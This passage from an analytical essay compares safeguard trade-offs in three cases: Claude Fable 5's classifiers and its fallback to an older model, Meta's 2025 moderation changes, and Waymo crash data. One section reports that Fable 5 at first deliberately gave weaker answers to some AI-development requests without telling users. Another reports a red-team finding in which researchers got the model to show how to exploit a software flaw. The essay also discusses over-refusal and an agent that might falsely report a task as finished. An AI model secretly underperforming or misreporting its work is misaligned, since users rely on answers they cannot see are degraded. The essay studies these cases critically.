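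Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals could do more harm when an AI agent is defending a system without supervision. A person notices a refusal and tries something else, but an agent might leave the system exposed and report that it has finished.

They also argue that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers, since attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders have to follow their employers' rules. In the formula, B − B₀ would be large and H − H₀ small. This is plausible, but some dangerous users do try the models with safeguards. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes several cases that Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed in September 2026. One user with ties to a military research institute asked for help with a research proposal to make a virus more transmissible. After Claude refused,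 the user tried to get help from less restricted models. Claude's refusal may have achieved little if those models were as good, but the user tried Claude first, which suggests that they were not quite equivalent.

### Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers that screen requests for possible misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The system notified the user of the switch.

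Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and says that Fable 5's is much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, the company blocked almost everything at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

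Anthropic has published several figures on how often the filters intervene:

- At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.
- In August, an update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests.
- In September, false-positive rates were lowest for biology, copying and AI development, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. This implies a higher rate for cybersecurity.

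None of these figures gives the share of harmless requests that the filters flag. The 5% figure includes requests that deserved a flag, and it averages over all users. Suppose 20 sessions in 1,000 concern biology, and the filters interrupt all of them, along with 10 of the other 980. The overall rate would be only 3%, even though biologists could not use the model for biology.

The 85% reduction doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better discrimination rather than a looser threshold. To work that out, an evaluator would also need to know how many dangerous requests each version of the filter missed. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which covers the release of Fable 5.1 in September, also gives a figure of 85%. The two figures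 may describe a single improvement, so combining them into a 98% reduction would be a mistake.

After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to an Opus model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. It-daily's *False Positives* reports that the filters also interrupted ordinary programming work in C, C++ and Rust, sometimes because a file contained a word such as "unsafe" or "hook". In one case, Fable 5 switched to Opus when asked to look for unused lines of code.

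Some of these interruptions followed a dispute over one weakness in the safeguards. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

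If Anthropic's tests are right, H − H₀ was close to zero for the behaviour that the new classifier blocked. Counted request by request, the classifier then prevented almost no harm and inconvenienced many programmers. But it may have helped restore access to the model, and Anthropic argues that a wide margin makes it less likely that someone who gets past the filter in a minor way will reach anything dangerous.

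### Scoring a switch to an older model

Switching to an older model falls between refusing a request and answering it in full. If the request is harmless, the user loses the difference in value between Fable's answer and Opus's. If it is harmful, the switch reduces the added harm from what Fable would have contributed to what Opus contributes. In an invented example, a legitimate user gets a value of 10 from Fable's answer, 8 from Opus's and 5 from the best outside source. Someone with harmful aims could do 100 more units of harm with Fable than with the outside source, and 10 more with Opus than with that source.

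| Response | Help lost if the user is legitimate | Harm added if the user is a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | 0 | 100 |
| Opus answers | 2 | 10 |
| Neither answers | 5 | 0 |

Fable should answer when the chance of misuse is below about 2.2%, and Opus should answer when it is between 2.2% and 23%. Above 23%, neither should answer. If Opus weren't available, Fable should answer when the chance of misuse is below 4.8%. A good substitute therefore justifies a broader filter, because each false positive does less harm.

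This argument strengthens Anthropic's case for most users, but not for specialists. If Opus's answer were worth only 5 to a molecular biologist, it would be no better than the outside source, and the threshold would go back to 4.8%. The requests where Fable could do the most harm are also likely to be those where it could help a scientist most, so B − B₀ and H − H₀ tend to rise together.

A test that records every switch as a refusal would give Anthropic a penalty of 5 for a false positive instead of 2, and a test that records it as an answer would give no penalty. Opus can also block the request, which makes the result a refusal. The harm from a flag also depends on the product. In the Claude apps, the switch is automatic by default, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Companies that use Fable through its API have to set up the switch themselves, and until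 they do, a flagged request stops.

The right baseline also depends on the decision. To decide whether to release Fable with a crude filter, Anthropic had to compare that with releasing nothing. By that comparison, a biologist whose request went to Opus was hardly worse off, since Opus was already the best Claude model available to most people. To decide whether to improve the filter, the company had to compare the crude filter with a more precise one. By that comparison, the biologist lost the full difference between the two models' answers. A critic can therefore consistently think that the release was right and that the false positives were a serious problem.

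### Weakened answers that users could not detect

At launch, Anthropic treated requests about building advanced AI differently from cybersecurity and biology requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to some of them without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected to this policy, which they found in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card.

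Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguard with visible switches to Opus 4.8. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and flag fewer harmless requests. Anthropic conceded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

The hidden safeguard would score better on a count of failures, since it had fewer false positives. But someone who sees a notice can go to another source, while someone who receives a weakened answer may rely on it. If a visible switch does 2 units of harm to a legitimate user and a hidden weak answer does 8, the hidden safeguard is better for legitimate users only if it affects fewer than a quarter as many of them. The developer would also receive few complaints about the hidden answers.

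### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

The hardest quantity to estimate is H − H₀. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured one part of it, which is whether language models make beginners more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading language models (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

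Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This comparison shows that about as many people would probably have succeeded without AI. Without the internet group, an evaluator might have attributed the four successes to AI.

The trial had so few successes that its result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the baseline is the internet group's 6.6%, that interval puts the true rate with AI between about 2% and 17%. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, and better evidence that it did not make success many times more likely.

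Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. AI users also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

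The trial used mid-2025 models without safety classifiers, so it did not measure how much help a filtered product would have given. The results are also weak evidence about newer models, because Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. The participants were beginners working alone, and a well-funded team might use the same model very differently.

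If the models hardly increased beginners' success in the trial, refusing an honest beginner would also have done little harm, apart from some lost time. It would be inconsistent to cite the trial as evidence that answering is safe while assuming that each refusal deprives a student of something valuable.

### Moving and fixed baselines

Hong and colleagues compared AI users with people who had no language models. A developer could instead compare its new model with the other models already available, which would usually make the added risk look smaller. Developers call the risk a model adds over a chosen baseline its marginal risk. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes static historical standards, which stay fixed at a particular date, from assessments of marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI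 and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already released, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

The choice of baseline matters because small increases compound. Suppose the annual chance of some catastrophe was 1% in 2023, and each of ten later releases raised it by 10% over the previous release. The tenth would bring the risk to about 2.6%, which is 159% above the 2023 level, but comparing it only with the ninth would show a 10% increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could conceal such a rise.

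A reasonable argument for a moving baseline is that it measures the risk a single developer's decision would add. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, blocking the same requests may not prevent much harm, and the developer might do more good by spending its money on something else. A fixed comparison with 2023 would miss this because it measures the total risk AI has created.

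However, a single decision can add more risk than it seems to. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that developers find it hard to assess a competitor's model and safeguards accurately. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of users even if a similar product already exists. Misusers may combine two models to do what neither would allow alone. And if several developers have similar rules, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a worse case, in which each company behaves recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

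Williams and colleagues found that, in October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last. In *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework to its newest model.

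Anthropic now uses both kinds of baseline. One threshold in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The policy compares the help such a model gives with what was possible using only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 can't make that help look smaller. But the company's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards gives a low score on one criterion if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same thing.

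A fixed baseline for measuring risk also doesn't commit a developer to keeping that risk low. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now says it cannot commit alone to following its recommendations for the whole industry, because if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It does promise regular reports on the overall level of risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi takes one purpose of these reports to be disclosing a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small.

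The argument for relaxing a filter after a competitor's release also tends to leave out the effect on legitimate users. The new model gives both attackers and legitimate users another source, so it raises both H₀ and B₀. In the first example above, the loss was 2 from refusing a legitimate user and 100 from answering a misuser, so the threshold was 2.0%. If the competitor's model halves both losses, the threshold stays at 2.0%. The filter now does half as much good, which may matter if it is expensive to run, but there is no reason to let riskier requests through.

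The threshold should rise only if attackers can switch more easily than legitimate users. If the new model halved the harm from answering but defenders couldn't use it at work, the threshold would be 3.8%. If it halved the loss to legitimate users from refusals but was no use to attackers, the threshold would fall to 1.0%. OpenAI's four conditions require evidence about the overall risk of severe harm, but not about what alternatives its legitimate users have.

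## Content moderation at Meta: wrongful removals and missed violations

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its automated moderation to remove fewer posts by mistake, expecting to miss more violations of its rules as a result. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff", according to an official of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, in Israel National News' *New ADL report reveals*. Meta has since published figures on both kinds of failure, but they are hard to compare.

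### What Meta changed and why

Meta's main stated reason for the change was mistaken removals. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) also presented the change as a return to free expression after governments and traditional media had pushed for more censorship. Ben Leiner, a business lecturer at the University of Virginia quoted in Fortune (2025), thought Meta wanted to please the incoming Trump administration and spend less on moderation.

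Meta's automated systems kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, but Meta began relying more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. It switched off some systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them, and gave others more information. It also raised the confidence its systems needed to remove a post, and sometimes required several reviews. For teenagers, it continued to hide content such as bullying without waiting for a report.

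Meta raised thresholds and gave some systems better information at the same time, so the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed to any change.

### Removals, reports and appeals

Facebook removed 730 million items of spam in the last quarter of 2024 and 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Its removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest number since 2018. These figures don't show whether users were better off. Removals can fall because Meta misses more violations, wrongly removes fewer harmless posts, or narrows its rules, or because people post fewer violations. In the same quarter, a bug also reduced Facebook's removals under its policy on organised hate.

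Meta also reports a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. In the first half of 2026, it acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation worldwide and found over 97% of them first, according to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content*. But this rate leaves out violating content that Meta never acted on. If its systems found 97 items, users reported 3 and nobody reported another 900, the proactive rate would still be 97%. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) makes the same objection to the measure.

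When Meta removes a post, it notifies the author, who can usually ask for another review. Both appeals and restored posts fell after the January changes, but neither figure measures how many mistakes Meta made. People can appeal correct removals and accept wrong ones, and Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) warns against treating appeals as a measure of accuracy. Restored posts don't measure mistakes either, because one successful appeal can restore many copies of the same post and Meta restores some posts that nobody appealed. Meta's *Restored content* (2022) also says the company may restore a post because a malicious link in it has become harmless, in which case the original removal was correct.

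Appeals also make wrongful removals more visible than missed violations. A user whose post is removed knows what happened and has a reason to complain. Someone who comes across a violent video may just scroll past it, and the target of a post that encourages an attack may never see it. Users who report a post can appeal if Meta leaves it up, but Meta's enforcement report excludes those appeals.

The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that users in the European Union needed 11–20 clicks to report illegal content, and that the appeal form didn't let them explain their case or submit evidence. In late 2026 the European Commission accepted Meta's commitment to reduce reporting to at most two clicks and to let people add an explanation and up to three files to an appeal.

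### Estimating wrongful removals

A better estimate of mistakes comes from checking a sample of removals, whether or not anyone complained. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers examine a sample of the content that Meta acted on and decide whether it really broke the rules. Precision is the share that did. To estimate the number of wrongful removals, Meta does the calculation separately for each type of violation and adds up the results:

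wrongful removals = sum of [removals × (1 − precision)]

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global precision figures, which were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was therefore a mistake, compared with one or two in ten in December 2024. The comparison is rough because the December estimate excluded large spam attacks and the later ones may not have.

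Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This is much lower than one removal in ten because it counts the same mistakes as a share of all posts rather than of removals. Since Meta removed less than 1% of all posts, this share would have been below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) raised the reduction to more than 75% on a weekly basis. Engadget noted that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated the first figure. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the fall is a by-product of looking for fewer violations. If Meta removed 10 million posts, 15% of them wrongly, and then cut removals to 5 million with the same error rate, mistakes would fall from 1.5 million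 to 750,000 without its decisions becoming more accurate.

Removing fewer posts at random would leave precision unchanged, so the same objection doesn't quite apply to it. But higher precision alone doesn't show better judgement, because raising the threshold for removal would normally increase precision by stopping the least certain removals first.

A single precision figure can also hide poor performance on rarer violations. In early 2025, Facebook removed more than 100 times as many items for spam as for hateful content. If precision were 91% for spam and 50% for hateful content, their combined precision would still be 90.6%. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) gives a similar reason for estimating mistakes by type, but the company's summary reports only an overall precision figure for each platform.

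### Prevalence

Meta measures missed violations by their prevalence, the percentage of content views that are of violating content. Reviewers look at a sample of views and decide whether the post in each one broke the rules. If 7 views in 10,000 are of violating posts, prevalence is 0.07%. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. It publishes a range to show the sampling uncertainty, or only an upper limit when a violation is too rare to measure precisely.

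Counting views instead of posts brings the measure closer to the net outcome. The ADL found an Instagram post joking about Hitler that had over 2.7 million views, and a count of missed posts would give it the same weight as a comment that nobody read. Prevalence also covers both violations that Meta removed too late and those it never found. But it assumes that harm is proportional to views, so a mild violation counts as much as a severe one in the same category with as many views. It also excludes private messages.

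Meta doesn't measure wrongful removals the same way. Removing a harmless post that would have reached a million people counts as one mistake, as does removing one that would have reached ten people. To compare the two failures fairly, an evaluator would need to estimate how many views the wrongly removed posts lost.

These are the main changes that Meta has reported since the end of 2024:

| Violation and platform | Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
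|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Q4 2024 to Q1 2025 | 0.06–0.07% → about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Q3 to Q4 2025 | 0.19–0.20% → 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.15–0.16% → 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
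| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.09–0.10% → 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |
| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | Q4 2024 to Q1 2025 | 0.06–0.07% → 0.07–0.08% | A spike in sharing in March |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Q3 to Q4 2025 | 0.06–0.07% → 0.09–0.11% | Changes to reviewer training and procedures |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.10–0.11% → 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |

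Meta says prevalence stayed consistent in most other areas, but by mid-2026 the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was about three times its level before the change.

It's unclear how much of that increase came from the new policy. Meta says the rise in the second quarter of 2025 resulted from its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is clear evidence that reducing wrongful removals increased missed violations. It attributes the next quarter's increase largely to changes in how it trained reviewers, who then labelled the samples differently. This is plausible, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) reported a similar effect before the policy changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced another measurement change, the use of AI tools, that would affect later reports.

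A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. Meta could separate them by applying the old and new thresholds to randomly chosen groups of users over the same period and having the same reviewers label samples from both groups.

The fall in nudity on Facebook is more encouraging, because overall precision did not get worse over the same period. That suggests Meta got better at telling violations from permitted content, although a change in one category would barely affect the overall figure. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that, in early tests, new systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If those results hold up in everyday use, the new systems would be better however an evaluator weighted the two failures.

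### Extra views for each avoided mistake

The trade has a break-even ratio like those in the earlier cases. Let ΔP be the increase in prevalence that the policy caused, V the total number of views, and ΔM the number of wrongful removals it avoided. Then

extra violating views per avoided mistake = (ΔP × V) / ΔM

The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by 2 to 3 views per 10,000 between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta's account of how it measures prevalence doesn't give V, the total number of views. ΔM, the change in the number of mistakes, can't be calculated from the claim that US mistakes halved, because Meta didn't say how many there had been. The reduction in mistakes also covers only the United States, while prevalence is global.

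The missing figures could determine whether someone supports the change. If Facebook had a trillion views in the quarter, the increase would amount to 200–300 million extra views of violent or graphic content. That would be 8–12 extra views per wrongful removal avoided if Meta avoided 25 million of them, or 40–60 if it avoided 5 million. Someone who thinks a wrongful removal does as much harm as 20 such views would approve of the change in the first case and oppose it in the second. Even with real numbers, the ratio would overstate the policy's harm if, as Meta says, part of the increase came from people sharing more of this content.

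### When the definition of a violation changes

Meta also changed some of its rules in January 2025. Fortune reports that the new policy on hateful conduct allowed users to call gay people mentally ill, while Holocaust denial and some slurs remained prohibited. Meta also deleted a sentence in the policy's rationale stating that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and may in some cases promote offline violence.

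A narrower rule can reduce prevalence without changing what anyone sees. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the old rules, and the new rules allow the posts in 3 of those views. Prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.07%. The change also affects the count of mistakes, because removing one of the newly allowed posts is now a wrongful removal.

*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. Meta's reports show no comparable rise in the prevalence of hateful conduct. Both findings could be right if Meta's new rules allow many of the comments the Center counted.

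The main disagreement about the rules is whether the newly permitted posts are harmful. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praises Meta for loosening policies that restricted important social speech, so he would count at least some of these posts as a benefit. A critic would count them as harm that Meta has stopped measuring. Reviewers could label the same sample of views under the old and new rules to show how much of any change came from the definition, but readers would still have to decide which definition was better.

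### Harm that an average hides

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily. The Board asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. Such effects could easily go unnoticed in a global average. If prevalence rose from 7 to 70 views in 10,000 for a group that accounts for 1% of views, and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would rise only from 7 to about 7.6.

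Meta says that by the end of 2025 it had committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 80% of the 326 Board recommendations it had responded to. That percentage gives every recommendation equal weight and doesn't show how many Meta has carried out.

The same group can also suffer from both types of failure. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's recognition that automated moderation made mistakes, and mentioned reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. After seeing the new hateful conduct policy, EFF objected that Meta was allowing dehumanising statements about vulnerable groups. Gay users might therefore lose fewer of their own posts but see more abuse. An evaluator would need figures on both wrongful removals and missed violations affecting gay users to judge the net effect on them.

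In January and February 2026, ADL researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram that they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, about 7.5% of the total. In 20 cases it said it lacked the capacity to review the report. These failures matter because Meta's policy now depends more on user reports. However, the ADL chose the items and decided that they broke the rules, and without a similar test from before 2025, the result can't show that the policy change made Instagram worse. Meta told Fox Business that its commitment to tackling antisemitism had not changed (*ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that Meta also denies that its 2025 changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content (*Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

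Meta's enforcement report also lacks data on wrongful account bans, which can do much more harm than the loss of one post. It has no figures for appeals against bans or for restored accounts. The Oversight Board has agreed to review, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

### Checking Meta's own figures

Meta decides what counts as a violation, chooses the samples, labels them and publishes the results. To reduce labelling errors, it sometimes has two people review a sample and a third settle any disagreement. This catches careless mistakes but can't correct an interpretation of the rules that all the reviewers share.

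An independent advisory group found Meta's methods sound but asked for more measures, according to Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes the accounting firm EY's conclusion that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated. Both reviews took place before Meta published any precision figures, so they are no evidence that mistakes have fallen since 2024.

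Meta says that publishing precision will hold it accountable for making fewer mistakes. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* adds that Meta has given more researchers access to its Content Library to study what people post. That could help them find violations Meta missed, but to check for wrongful removals, they would need a random sample of the posts Meta took down.

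## Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Outsiders can check the safety of driverless taxis more easily than they can check Meta's moderation. In the United States, companies that operate self-driving cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Police databases cover human drivers' crashes. But companies report many minor bumps that people never would, so a direct comparison can make driverless taxis look more dangerous than human drivers even if the taxis are safer.

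### From reported contacts to comparable crashes

Until June 2025, NHTSA required driverless taxi companies to report even the slightest contact. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't even then. About half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

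For IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to count only the crashes that would also appear in police records if a person had been driving. They started with every report that companies filed on self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Records filed with NHTSA | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
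| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to police | 159 |
| Those involving a Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

The fourth row, about 22% of the 736 crashes, required the most judgement. The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened. They usually excluded crashes in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

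Waymo is the only company that publishes the mileage needed to turn its crash count into a rate. Its cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

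A headline total would have made driverless Waymos look more dangerous than human drivers. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymos, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Totals also rise with mileage. Waymo's police-reportable crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its driverless mileage more than quadrupled, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

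The result depends on subjective decisions about which crashes were police-reportable, but those decisions would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. The researchers counted 64 of the 372 crashes, including 39 they were unsure about. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the crashes were police-reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

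As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at how many reports mentioned police involvement. The share was 68% for crashes they considered clearly reportable, 42% for doubtful ones and 16% for the rest. They suggest their count may therefore be too high, but those percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Either way, the discrepancy is far too small to close the gap with human drivers.

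Some of the more detailed results are weak because they rest on very few crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

### Waymo's own figures and the differences between cities

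Waymo's own comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The method comes from papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first comparison, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers have therefore examined the method, but not Waymo's latest results. The company provides the underlying data for download.

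The IIHS and Waymo results differ most in San Francisco and Austin:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo and people | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and people |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 (76% lower) | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% lower) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 (35% lower) | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 (71% lower) | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% lower) |
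| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 (3% higher) | 0.52 and 3.25 (84% lower) |
| Atlanta | – | 0.81 and 6.44 (87% lower) |

The IIHS result for Austin means little, since it rests on two crashes in about half a million miles. The San Francisco result is more puzzling, because IIHS put the injury crash rate for human drivers there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71.

Part of the reason is that Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report. If 32% go unreported, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. That leaves more than a threefold difference, and geography probably explains much of it. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around San Francisco, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and busy districts tend to have higher crash rates.

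The adjustment for location is reasonable, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But the result then depends on a model of where driving is dangerous, built by the company being judged. IIHS's simpler baseline probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Even so, IIHS found 76% fewer injury crashes there, so Waymo does much better than human drivers under both methods.

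Waymo's table also shows why percentage reductions are a poor way to rank cities. Across cities, the injury rate for Waymo's cars varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varied from 1.95 to 6.71. San Francisco has the largest percentage reduction mainly because its human rate is the highest.

There is much less evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about one, on average, in their first 50 million miles, and they had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

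### Empty cars and extra miles

Robotaxis often travel empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 25 (81%) damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes (55%) that involved occupied Waymos. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people to injure, rather than from better driving.

Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as injuries did, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the result. If the aim is to estimate harm to the public, an injury avoided because a seat was empty still counts as a benefit.

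However, crash rates per mile don't account for the miles robotaxis add. At the IIHS rates, police-reportable crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than about three miles for every mile of human driving they replaced. A robotaxi trip that replaced a bus ride or a walk might replace no human driving, so even a very safe robotaxi could add crashes.

Waymo's effect on the total number of crashes depends on how much human driving each robotaxi mile replaces, which neither Waymo's figures nor the IIHS study measures. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% for its service to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. Traffic growth is the wrong test because a small service whose trips mostly replaced bus rides could add crashes while barely changing total traffic.

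### Newer cars as a baseline

Averages for human drivers include people in old cars. Someone deciding between a robotaxi service and a fleet of new cars with human drivers needs to compare the robotaxis with human drivers in new cars, which often have automatic emergency braking and other safety features.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo made this comparison with insurance claims for damage and injuries to others, over about 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results:

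| Human baseline | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% lower | 92% lower |
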